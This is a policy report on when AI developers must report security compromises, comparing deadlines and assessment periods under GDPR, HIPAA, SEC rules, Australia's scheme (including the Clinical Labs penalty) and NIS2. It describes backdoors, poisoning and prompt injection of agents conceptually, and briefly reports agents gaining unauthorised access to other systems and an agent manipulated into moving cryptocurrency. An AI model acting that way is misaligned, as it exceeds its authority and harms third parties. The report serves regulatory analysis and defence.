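# Deadlines and exemptions in mandatory reporting of AI security compromises

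## What a notification rule consists of, and how an AI model can be compromised

A notification rule is a law that requires an organisation to report a breach or incident to an authority, to the people affected, or to both. The most familiar rules cover personal data, and require a company that loses its customers' records to tell a regulator, and often the customers, within a set time. Many of these rules give the organisation time to investigate before the deadline starts to run. Some, such as Australia's data breach scheme, drop the duty when quick action has made serious harm unlikely. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now written reporting duties for AI developers too. An AI model differs from a customer database in that a thief who copies it can go on using it whatever its developer does next, and someone who tampers with it may leave changes that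 are hard to find and undo. Anyone drafting a rule for AI developers therefore has to ask whether it still makes sense to allow time for assessment and leniency for quick repair.

### The parts of a notification rule

Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has nearly every part a notification rule can have. Companies consult *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) to learn how regulators interpret each part. The guidelines come from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators that enforce the GDPR.

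A rule needs a covered event, the kind of incident that must happen for the rule to apply. The GDPR covers breaches of security that destroy, lose, alter or expose personal data, whether by accident or by attack. The EDPB sorts these breaches by what they damage: confidentiality (someone sees data they should not), integrity (someone changes the data) or availability (the organisation can no longer access the data). A rule also needs a harm threshold. Under the GDPR, the organisation must report unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A hospital that cannot open its patients' records for a few hours probably has to report, since it may have to cancel operations, while a media company that cannot send its newsletter probably does not.

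Under the GDPR, the time limit for reporting a breach starts when the organisation becomes "aware" of it, which the EDPB takes to mean having a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. Before that point, the organisation may carry out a short investigation (the assessment period), during which it does not count as aware. The GDPR doesn't specify how long this period may last, but the EDPB expects the investigation to begin as soon as possible and warns that a slow one can itself amount to a failure to notify. Once aware, the organisation must report without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours, and it must give reasons for any later report. During those 72 hours it also makes a second assessment, of how serious the risk is.

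The notice goes to the national data protection authority, and also to the affected individuals if the risk to them is high. A contractor that handles data for someone else tells its client, without weighing the risk first. Failure to notify can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, and the regulator can punish poor security as a separate offence. The GDPR's duty to tell the regulator has few exemptions beyond the harm threshold, whereas other laws add separate ones for encrypted data, police investigations or timely repair.

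Some of these settings may soon change. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, backed a 96-hour deadline and a threshold of likely high risk, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The 72-hour deadline remains for now because talks with the European Parliament cannot begin until its members settle their own position, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

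Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, argue that a reporting duty is unenforceable unless it specifies a recipient, a trigger, a period and a consequence. They found 27 provisions outside the United States and China that impose or recommend some form of AI incident reporting. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only six set a defined reporting period. Their test is a little too strict, since regulators do apply open standards such as "without undue delay", but a defined period makes it much easier to prove that a report was late.

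### From occurrence to report

Notification rules differ on which moment between a breach and its report starts the reporting period. Suppose an intruder copies a company's customer file on 1 March.

| Date | Moment | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Occurrence | The intruder copies the file |
| 20 March | Detection | A monitoring tool flags unusual traffic from a server |
| 21 March, noon | Suspicion | An analyst notices that the server held customer records |
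| 24 March, noon | Reasonable belief | Logs show that the file left the network |
| 27 March, noon | Report | The GDPR's 72 hours run out |

Under the EDPB's interpretation, the 72-hour clock starts on 24 March. If it started at suspicion, the 72 hours would end at noon on 24 March, just as the company became certain. If it started at occurrence, the deadline would pass on 4 March, sixteen days before the first alert, and no company could meet it. The drawback of starting the clock late is that the nineteen days in which nobody noticed the theft do not count against the company under the reporting deadline. Its only legal reason to look harder for breaches is its separate duty to keep adequate security, which in the EDPB's view includes the ability to detect breaches promptly.

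When the clock starts also depends on how the rule defines the covered event. The EDPB gives the example of a lost USB key holding unencrypted personal data. The owner may never learn whether anyone read the files, but the loss itself is certain, so the clock starts when the owner notices it. Similarly, an AI developer that finds an intruder in the system holding its model may never establish whether the intruder made a copy. The clock would start at once under a rule that covers unauthorised access, but might never start under one that covers only copying.

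### What notification is for

Similar notification rules can serve different purposes, and the right deadline depends on the purpose. One purpose is to let victims protect themselves. The EDPB points out that a notice can explain the risks to people and the steps they can take, such as changing a password. The notice has to arrive while those steps still help and be accurate enough to act on. An exemption for harm already averted suits this purpose well, because a person who is no longer in danger doesn't need to act.

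A regulator or security agency, by contrast, wants a first report within hours or days, even if it contains little detail. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues that reports give governments the visibility to respond to new risks, especially those that governments are best placed to address. An agency also has reason to distrust exemptions that rest on the company's own judgement, since it may know of linked attacks unknown to the company. Existing US rules follow this pattern. According to Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023), a federal review found that consumer and privacy rules allow from a week to two months, while agencies concerned with national or economic security usually want reports within hours or days.

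Reports meant to help a whole industry learn can come later but need fuller facts. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) credits systematic incident monitoring with safety gains in aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. These reports should include near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents but did not. An exemption for timely repair would remove the cases in which a response worked. Companies also have to be willing to report candidly. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, cite the EU's aviation rules, which make reporting mandatory, remove identifying details and treat the person reporting non-punitively.

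That is in tension with deterrence, the remaining purpose. A company that expects to disclose its failures and face the consequences has a reason to invest in security beforehand. For deterrence, the length of the deadline matters less than the certainty that the facts will come out. An exemption for quick repair rewards a fast response, but it also tempts the company to judge its own response generously.

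### Weights, training data and fine-tuning

A modern AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers that govern this arithmetic are the model's weights, and a large model has many billions of them. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on examples from its training data, measuring how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the model performs well on examples that were not in its training data. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, selected set of examples, for instance to teach the model to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests.

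A model's weights are data in files, so anyone who copies them has a model that works exactly as well as the original. People cannot read a model's behaviour from its weights the way a programmer reads code, so an unwanted change can go unnoticed among billions of similar-looking numbers.

### How attackers compromise a model

A model compromise is unauthorised access to, copying of, or alteration of an AI model, its training data or the systems that run it. The clearest case is exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of the model's weights out of secure storage. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give developers a reason to deploy carefully. It reports no confirmed,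 publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

An attacker can also change a model without stealing it. Poisoning means tampering with the training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. Someone with access to the weights can alter them directly, for instance with a small amount of unauthorised fine-tuning. Either method can install a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present, so that the model passes ordinary tests. *A new day has dawned* (Gold, 2026), an article for lawyers, contrasts the evidence of poisoning with that of an ordinary breach such as data theft, where investigators look for log entries that either exist or do not. With a poisoned model, they may have only a statistical shift in its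 outputs, which can look like normal drift.

An attacker can copy a model without breaking in, by sending thousands of queries through its public interface and using the answers to build an approximation of the original. As Gold notes, each query may look legitimate because the attacker is using the service as designed. A rule that covers "unauthorised access" could miss this kind of copying, unless breaking the terms of service makes the access unauthorised.

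Attackers can also target agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account, and often keeping a memory of earlier work. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, plant false entries in its memory, or compromise one of its tools. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that these attacks happen while the model is in use, not during training. The weights can be sound, so a developer who checks only the weights will find nothing wrong.

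Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks on the model itself. An intruder can also use these ordinary methods to reach a file of weights.

### A taxonomy of AI security incidents

Organisations that suffer such attacks have lacked a standard way of describing them. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) drew one up in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* after asking twelve specialists what they would want from a report. Their scheme describes the vulnerability (the weakness) separately from the incident (the event in which someone exploited it), because one poisoned public dataset may lead to incidents at every company that trained on it, and one attack may exploit several weaknesses. A vulnerability report gives the model's version and the origin of its data, weights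 and code. An incident report covers who had access, which defences were in place, the attacker's intent, the harm, and whether other systems may share the problem.

Three of the researchers then labelled the same five incidents independently. Their agreement averaged 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two people share divided by the number that either of them used. That is a decent score, but the test was very small. They disagreed most about how to classify the harm, and also had trouble judging whether an incident would generalise to other systems. Under a harm threshold, a developer would have to answer much the same questions within days of an attack. Early readers also found the form bureaucratic, and it does not yet cover agents, but the European standards body ETSI chose it as the basis for a reporting standard. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI);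 AI Incident Reporting* (2026) sets aside a separate part for security.

Bieringer and colleagues define an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and also leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. A notification rule that used this definition would cover only events that led to harm. It would probably cover stolen model weights, since the listed harms include breaches of laws that protect intellectual property, but probably not a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

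### Why personal-data law may not apply

Most breach laws apply when someone acquires personal information. A thief who takes a model's weights has not taken anyone's social security number, and a saboteur who poisons a model may not have opened any customer records. Gold's example is a poisoned credit-scoring model that misjudges one demographic group. The people it turns down are harmed, but no one has acquired a "record" in the statutory sense.

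The gap is narrower under the GDPR than under laws that cover only the acquisition of personal data, because the GDPR also covers its alteration. An attacker who falsifies real people's entries in a training set has arguably caused an integrity breach, but one who adds invented examples has not. Stolen weights are a harder case, since models sometimes memorise passages of their training data, including personal details, which a thief might be able to extract. Even where the GDPR applies, a developer with a poisoned model may not know the approximate number of people and records concerned, which a notification is supposed to include.

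The same difficulty arises wherever a government handles AI incidents through a reporting channel it built for something else. Schwab and colleagues observe that such a channel keeps its original trigger, so an AI incident that involves no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not have to be reported, however severe it is. Lawmakers can adapt the trigger. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for example, tells firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. Company practice has a similar gap. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that data leaks fit established incident response, but model theft and attacks on a model's integrity mostly do not.

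### Compromise of a model and harm by a model

Model compromise is easy to confuse with the harm that a model does to others. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although nobody had stolen or altered the developers' models. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives examples of both kinds of problem. In one case, a British traffic camera read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate and officials fined an unrelated driver, but no attacker was involved. In another, someone allegedly used fraudulent prompts to make an AI trading agent transfer 55.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether out of a wallet.

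Most official definitions focus on harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that the OECD's definition and the EU AI Act's both depend mainly on harm that has already happened. Pustozerova and colleagues conclude that a compromise therefore falls outside the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems unless it produces one of the listed harms. If an attacker plants instructions in an agent's memory and the agent acts on them a month later, the provider's duty arises, at the earliest, when the damage occurs.

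## When the clock starts and how much time is allowed for assessment

Breach laws start the clock at different points as an organisation learns what has happened. The GDPR's 72 hours run from when the organisation becomes aware of a breach. The US health privacy rules count from the day it discovered the breach or should have discovered it, and the US securities rules count from the day it decides that an incident matters to investors. Australia has one starting point for investigating and another for reporting. The starting point often matters more than the length of the deadline, because a company that wants more time will look for it wherever the law relies on the company's own judgement.

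### Awareness, discovery and determination

Under the GDPR, a company is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred. How soon that happens depends on how the company learns of the breach. If someone tells a bank that they have received someone else's statement and encloses it as proof, the bank is aware at once. If a company's contractor suffers the breach, the company becomes aware when the contractor tells it. If the bank's own staff notice a possible intrusion, the EDPB allows a short investigation before the bank counts as aware. A dispute over whether the report was late is then likely to depend on when that investigation should have ended.

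The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US law on the privacy of medical records, leaves less room for that argument. Its breach notification rule treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The regulations define this diligence as the business care and prudence expected of someone trying to meet a legal requirement in similar circumstances. The organisation is treated as knowing what any of its employees or agents knows, except the person who committed the breach. If a technician notices on 1 March that someone has copied patient files but doesn't tell a manager until April, the clock still starts on 1 March.

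Under HIPAA, a hospital or insurer must tell affected patients about a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 calendar days of discovering it. The same limit applies to telling the Department of Health and Human Services if the breach affects 500 people or more, while smaller breaches can wait for an annual report. HIPAA has no separate assessment period, so any investigation uses up part of the 60 days, including work to show that the risk is low enough for an exception. The 60 days are an outer limit, so a hospital that has everything it needs on day 10 but waits until day 60 to write to its patients has probably broken the rule.

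The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, chose a later starting point. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, as adopted in 2023, a listed company must publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company's own decision starts the clock, but it must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. The SEC's release accompanying the rule gives examples of unreasonable delay, such as postponing the board committee meeting that would decide the question or rewriting response procedures during an incident to allow more time.

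Item 1.05 also has a national-security delay, because the disclosure is public and attackers can read it. Only the US Attorney General can invoke the delay, by determining that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and notifying the SEC in writing. The Attorney General can then postpone disclosure for up to 30 days, and for up to 30 more if the risk continues. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days, but only for a risk to national security. After that, only an SEC order can extend the delay. HIPAA has a simpler version, under which a law enforcement official can ask the organisation to delay its notices, for up to 30 days if the request is oral.

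### Suspicion and belief in the Australian scheme

Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme is the clearest model of a statutory assessment period. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) runs the scheme under Part IIIC of the Privacy Act 1988. Since February 2018, the scheme has applied to government agencies, businesses with an annual turnover above A$3 million and some smaller businesses, such as private health providers.

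The scheme applies to "eligible" data breaches. Under section 26WE, a breach is eligible if personal information is accessed or disclosed without authorisation, or lost, and a reasonable person would conclude that serious harm to someone is likely. OAIC guidance defines "likely" as more probable than not. Section 26WG lists the factors to consider, including how sensitive the information is, who may have it and whether they could get past any encryption. Under section 26WF, a breach stops being eligible if the organisation acts in time to make serious harm unlikely.

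Section 26WH applies once an organisation is aware of reasonable grounds to suspect an eligible breach but does not yet have reasonable grounds to believe that one occurred. In an example from the OAIC's guidance, a medical practice keeps its paper records with a storage company. Burglars break into the warehouse, and the storage company cannot tell at first whether they took the patient files. Both organisations now have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, but under section 26WJ only one of them needs to carry out an assessment. They have reasonable grounds to believe a breach occurred once the storage company confirms that the files are gone and the practice concludes that serious harm to its patients is likely.

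According to the OAIC, a suspicion starts the clock once a compliance officer or someone of suitable seniority has the information, and an organisation should not delay the assessment until its chief executive or board has heard. HIPAA's rule is broader, because a junior employee's knowledge can start the clock.

Once an organisation suspects a breach, section 26WH(2) requires it to carry out a "reasonable and expeditious" assessment and to take all reasonable steps to finish within 30 days. The OAIC counts calendar days, starting on the day after the organisation became aware of the grounds for suspicion. It expects organisations to treat 30 days as a maximum wherever possible and to finish much sooner, since the risk to individuals often grows with time. But day 30 is not an absolute limit. An organisation that overruns can defend itself by showing that it tried to finish in time and had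 good reasons for the delay, and the OAIC recommends keeping a record of both.

An organisation's duty to report starts when it believes a reportable breach has occurred, even if that is on the third day of the assessment. Under section 26WK, it must then give the Commissioner a short statement "as soon as practicable", with its contact details, a description of the breach, the kinds of information involved and what individuals should do. Under section 26WL, it must also notify individuals as soon as practicable after completing the statement. The two notices need not go out together. *Act on your suspicions*, by the law firm Mallesons, reports that the OAIC often expects to hear within one or two days of an organisation forming its belief, even if the letters to individuals take longer.

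Under section 26WQ, the Commissioner can waive notification or postpone the notices to individuals, after considering the public interest and any advice from law enforcement or the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. Parliament of Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Notifiable Data Breaches) Bill 2016 Explanatory Memorandum* (2016) gives the example of a notice that would reveal a security flaw before anyone could fix it. Under section 26WR, the Commissioner can also order an organisation to notify when it has decided not to. OAIC's *Guide to Privacy Regulatory Action* (2020) explains that failing to assess, like failing to notify, is an interference with privacy under section 13(4A), so a company can face a penalty for a bad investigation as well as for a late report.

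### How long organisations take

The OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024* (2025) covers 595 notifications. Organisations identified 66% of the breaches less than 30 days after they occurred, and notified the OAIC of 52% less than 10 days after becoming aware of the incident. The notification figure is only an approximate measure of compliance with the 30-day assessment limit. It counts from awareness of the incident, which can come before any reason to suspect serious harm, and it covers both the assessment and the time between believing a breach is notifiable and reporting it.

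Pinsent Masons reports that organisations notified more than 75% of breaches within 30 days in the first half of 2025. The share was 74% in the first half of 2020, so five years of experience with the scheme seem to have made little difference. Notifications grew to 1,205 in 2025, according to OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*, and OAIC (2026) statistics released in October 2026 showed a further rise.

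More recent figures come from the security firm Adaca, which obtained records of almost 4,800 notifications made since 2022. According to Information Age's *Govt agencies taking three months to report data breaches* (2026), Adaca found that 18.6% took more than 30 days in the first half of 2026, down from 27.4% in 2024. The article doesn't specify whether this covers all organisations or only government agencies. Its main comparison is between agencies, which took an average of 108 days to report, and companies in eleven other industries, which took an average of three. Three days is hard to accept as a mean, because if a fifth of companies take more than 30 days, their mean must be above six. It may be a median, in which case the contrast with the agencies' 108 days is misleading.

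None of these figures includes an organisation that investigated, wrongly decided that it had nothing to report and never learned otherwise.

The statistics also don't show how much delay occurs after an assessment ends. In a submission on reform of the Privacy Act, the OAIC (2020) described a growing tendency for organisations to finish their assessment within 30 days and then spend months working out exactly whom to notify. These organisations argued that they were still notifying "as soon as practicable". In the first half of 2020, 12% of notifications reached the OAIC after more than 60 days and 5% after more than 121. iTnews' *OAIC finds 'multiple' Australian companies downplaying data breaches* also quotes the regulator complaining of assessments that ran well beyond 30 days, followed by significant further delays before individuals were told.

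### The penalty against Australian Clinical Labs

The first civil penalty case under Australia's Privacy Act concerned an assessment that finished on time. Australian Clinical Labs, one of the country's largest private pathology businesses, bought the assets of a smaller firm, Medlab, in December 2021. On or shortly before 25 February 2022, the ransomware group Quantum encrypted files on Medlab's computers and threatened to publish its data within 48 hours. That night StickmanCyber, the outside security firm for Australian Clinical Labs, called the threat "merely a scare tactic" and suggested preparing a statement that no data had left the network. StickmanCyber stopped looking for signs of theft on 1 March and delivered its report the next day, after 44.5 hours of work.

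By 21 March the company had decided that the attack was not an eligible data breach. Four days later the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, warned Medlab that it might have been the victim of ransomware and reminded it that it might have to notify. The company replied the same day that it did not believe any data had left its systems. On 16 June the agency wrote again, because the group had published 86 gigabytes of Medlab's data on the dark web. The data came from a system that held information on more than 223,000 people. That afternoon a senior manager accepted that the company probably had to notify. Medlab gave the Commissioner its statement on 10 July, 24 days after the second warning and 135 days after the attack.

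In *Australian Information Commissioner v Australian Clinical Labs Limited (No 2)*, Justice Halley (2025) found that by 2 March the company knew enough for a reasonable person to suspect an eligible breach, regardless of its adviser's view. The 30 days ended on 1 April, and the company reached its decision eleven days before then. It still broke section 26WH because its assessment was not reasonable. StickmanCyber had monitored only 3 of at least 127 affected computers and had not looked into Quantum's methods to see whether the group was likely to have stolen data. It had also relied on a single firewall log, which it did not open until about four hours after the ransom demand first appeared. Medlab's firewalls deleted their logs after an hour, so much of the evidence of a theft had probably gone by then. The company knew how limited the work was, and Halley held that it could not reasonably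 rely on that work alone.

The company separately breached section 26WK by sending the statement late. It admitted that it could have sent it within two or three days of 16 June, and Halley observed that the required contents are not especially onerous.

The penalty was A$5.8 million, made up of A$4.2 million for poor security, A$800,000 for the failed assessment and A$800,000 for the late notice. The maximum for each of the last two was about A$2.2 million. The company also paid A$400,000 towards the Commissioner's costs. Halley took into account that the company had not acted deliberately, had cooperated and had admitted the breaches. Even so, the A$1.6 million for the failed assessment and late notice was about 0.16% of the company's revenue that year, which looks like a weak deterrent. Parliament has since raised the maximum penalty for serious interferences with privacy to A$50 million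 or more.

The case is a limited precedent because the two sides agreed on the facts and the penalty, so nobody argued in court that a company should be able to trust the specialists it hires. In a contested case, a court might judge differently what counts as a reasonable assessment.

### The same attack under four rules

The Medlab dates make it possible to compare the starting points, although only the Australian rule applied to the attack.

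| Rule | What starts the clock | Date in the Medlab case | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Reasonable certainty that personal data are compromised | 2 March at the latest | 5 March |
| HIPAA | Discovery, including what diligence would have revealed | 25 February | 26 April at the latest |
| Australia | Reasonable grounds to believe, after an assessment | 16 June | About 19 June |
| SEC Item 1.05 | The company's finding that the incident is material | Whenever the company makes that finding | Four business days later |

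Much of the gap between the European and Australian dates comes from the definition of a breach. Under the GDPR, losing access to personal data is a breach, so the company would have been aware of one once it confirmed that ransomware had encrypted patient records. US health officials likewise presume a breach when ransomware encrypts medical files. The Australian definition requires access, disclosure or loss, and the company persuaded itself for months that none of these had happened. A sound assessment might well have led to a report in early April.

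The SEC row has no date because the company itself would have set it. A company that believed its adviser in March would have had nothing to disclose until June, and the SEC would have had to show that the belief was unreasonable.

The attackers eventually resolved the question by publishing what they had taken. Someone who steals model weights to use them doesn't have the same reason to publish, so an AI developer that wrongly closes its assessment may never receive a message like the one of 16 June.

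### Discouraging slow investigations

If the clock starts only when a company makes its own finding, the company has an incentive to investigate slowly, because each extra day of inquiry postpones bad publicity. To counter this, the SEC bans unreasonable delay in reaching the finding, which still leaves companies time to deal with complicated incidents. But the regulator has to prove that a delay was unreasonable, mostly from the company's internal records.

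HIPAA discourages organisations from ignoring signs of a breach. The clock starts when a diligent organisation would have known about the breach, so ignoring an alert doesn't delay the deadline. This rule works best where everyone agrees on what diligence involves. Hospitals have had years to learn what adequate logs look like, but investigators of a tampered AI model would have no comparable standard to apply.

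A fixed limit that runs from suspicion leaves less discretion. In its 2020 submission, the OAIC proposed that organisations should have to notify it as soon as practicable after forming a belief, and no later than 30 days after they first had grounds for suspicion. They would then have five more days to tell individuals. An organisation that spent 28 days on its assessment would have two left to report. For complicated investigations that could not finish in time, the OAIC proposed accepting an incomplete notice and giving the Commissioner the power to order further investigation and a further notice. It also asked for penalties for missing the new limits. The OAIC's current guidance still gives only "as soon as practicable" for the step from belief to notice.

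The proposed limit would not have caught Australian Clinical Labs, because an organisation that decides it has no eligible breach never forms the belief that triggers the report. The Australian scheme guards against a wrong decision of this kind in two ways. The assessment must be reasonable, which a court can enforce afterwards, and the Commissioner can order notification under section 26WR. That power is useful only if the Commissioner knows about the incident, and in this case the government's cyber security agency had heard about it months before the company notified the Commissioner. A drafter could close that gap by requiring the organisation to send the regulator a short record whenever it ends an assessment without notifying, and to reopen the assessment when a public authority passes on new evidence.

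### Discouraging premature reports

A clock that starts at suspicion, by contrast, leads to over-reporting if no assessment period comes before the report. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and a company with only hours to decide will report many of them as a precaution. This burdens both the company and the recipients. Parliament of Australia kept minor breaches out of the scheme because reporting them would burden organisations, risk "notification fatigue" among individuals and bring no benefit where a notice would not help to reduce harm.

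Companies can file such reports even when the deadline runs from a finding of materiality. After Item 1.05 took effect, some companies used it to disclose incidents they had not found material, presumably to be safe. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, encouraged companies to disclose such incidents under a different item of the form, so that investors would not mistake them for material ones.

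The number of reports also depends heavily on the harm threshold. In 2019 Australia had 3.9 notified breaches per 100,000 people, while the United Kingdom, which then applied the GDPR, had 17.8 over roughly the same period. The OAIC attributed the difference to Australia's higher threshold of serious harm and its exclusion of most small businesses and state agencies. A lawmaker who wants to start the clock early without receiving too many reports can therefore raise the threshold, but this is risky where the harm is hard to judge at first, as it would be with a stolen or altered AI model.

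To prevent premature reports, Australia requires organisations that only suspect an incident to assess it rather than report it. The suspicion must also rest on reasonable grounds, so a single unexplained alert may not be enough. But during the assessment, the regulator may not know about the incident and so may be unable to warn other organisations that the same attacker may be targeting.

Limiting who receives an early report, and how much it must contain, makes a false alarm less harmful. A brief confidential notice to a regulator, which the company can withdraw if the suspicion proves unfounded, does far less damage than a letter to every customer or a public filing that moves the share price. The Australian practice of notifying the regulator before individuals already partly achieves this. A company has less reason to delay admitting a suspicion if it knows that an early notice will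 stay confidential and that it can correct the details later.

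## How long reporting deadlines are in other sectors, and how reports are staged

Several cybersecurity laws give companies between four hours and three days to send a brief first report to a regulator or security agency, not the public, and most require fuller reports later. These laws are meant to protect services such as electricity, banking and cloud computing, so they can apply even when no personal data are at risk. They are therefore a closer model than privacy law for reporting by an AI developer that has lost control of its model weights.

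### Deadlines in seven laws

| Law | Starting event | First report | Later reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | Fuller notification within 72 hours of awareness; final report a month after that notification | National incident response team or competent authority |
| DORA (EU, finance) | Classification of an incident as major | 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 hours after awareness | Intermediate report 72 hours after the first; final report a month after the intermediate one | National financial supervisor |
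| Cyber Resilience Act (EU, digital products) | Awareness of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | 24 hours | Fuller notification within 72 hours of awareness; final report 14 days after a fix is available (vulnerability) or a month after the notification (incident) | National incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| CIRCIA (US, not yet in force) | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred, or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | Updates when there is substantial new information | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
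| Banking incident rule (US) | The bank's determination that a notifiable incident has occurred | 36 hours | None specified | The bank's main federal regulator |
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (Australia) | Awareness of the incident and its impact | 12 hours if it significantly affects the availability of an asset, otherwise 72 hours | A written record, if the first report was oral | Australian Signals Directorate |
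| CERT-In directions (India) | Noticing the incident or hearing of it from someone else | 6 hours | Further details within a reasonable time | CERT-In, the national cyber response agency |

NIS2, the second EU directive on network and information security, takes effect through national laws. Member states had to pass these by October 2024, and many were late. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Manufacturers of hardware and software have had to report under the Cyber Resilience Act since 11 September 2026. The US banking rule and the Australian and Indian duties all date from 2022.

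The US Congress also passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies don't have to report under it until CISA issues a detailed rule. The agency missed its statutory deadline of October 2025, then set a target of May 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). It missed a further target in September and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) reports that the review was still under way on 11 November, and the rule's final terms are unknown. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The two deadlines are unlikely to change, since Congress wrote them into the statute,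 but the number of companies that must comply may well change. CISA's 2024 draft would have covered about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

The US banking rule has a shorter deadline than CIRCIA, but its 36 hours begin only when the bank has determined that an incident has seriously disrupted its business or is reasonably likely to. The regulators had originally proposed to start the 36 hours when the bank believed in good faith that such an incident had occurred. India's six hours start when someone notices the incident, which leaves little time to find out what it is.

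Under DORA, a bank's first report is due within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If classification takes more than 24 hours, only the four-hour deadline applies. Suppose a bank becomes aware of an incident at 9 a.m. on Monday. If it classifies the incident as major at 3 p.m., the report is due at 7 p.m. If it classifies it at 8 a.m. on Tuesday, the report is due at 9 a.m., only an hour later. If it classifies it at noon on Wednesday, the report is due at 4 p.m. that day. The 24-hour limit therefore shortens the four hours only for a bank that takes between 20 and 24 hours to classify the incident. If a bank takes longer, a supervisor would have to challenge the slow classification itself.

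Some of these laws could cover the compromise of an AI model. India's list of reportable incidents names attacks and suspicious activity affecting AI systems. But CERT-In later said the six-hour limit was meant for more serious cases, such as data breaches and large-scale intrusions. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that sells software with a built-in AI model might have to report a backdoor that could expose users' data or run malicious code on their computers.

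### The reports that NIS2 requires

The EU's NIS2 directive has the clearest system of staged reporting, in which a company sends a short early notice, then fuller reports as it learns more. Article 23 sets out what each report must contain.

The company must send the early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. The warning goes to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), a group of specialists who help victims of cyberattacks, or to another competent authority. The company has to say only that an incident has happened, whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and whether the incident could affect other countries.

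The incident notification is due within 72 hours of the same moment. It updates the early warning and adds a first assessment of the incident's severity and impact. The company must include any indicators of compromise it has found. These are technical traces of an attack, such as the address of a server the intruder used, that other organisations can search for in their own systems.

Within a month of the notification, the company must submit a final report that describes the incident in detail and gives its likely root cause, the measures the company has taken or is still taking, and any cross-border effects. If the incident is ongoing at that point, the company submits a progress report instead, and the final report is due within a month of the end of its response. The authority can ask for an update before the final report.

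EU lawmakers chose this sequence to balance two aims, which they explain in recital 101 of the directive, reproduced in *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*. Fast reports help stop an incident from spreading and let the victim ask for help, while detailed reports let whole sectors learn from it. A single deadline would serve one aim at the expense of the other, because a company rarely knows the root cause after 24 hours, and a warning sent after a month is of little use to the next target.

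The early warning is short because it only has to alert the authority and let the company ask for help. The answers to its two questions are enough to determine the next steps. If the company suspects a crime, the CSIRT must advise it on reporting to the police, and if the incident affects other member states, the authorities there need to know. The CSIRT should reply within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the company wants it, advice on limiting the damage. Article 23 also provides that notifying does not in itself increase the company's liability. This removes one reason to wait for certainty before reporting, although the authority can still penalise any poor security the report reveals.

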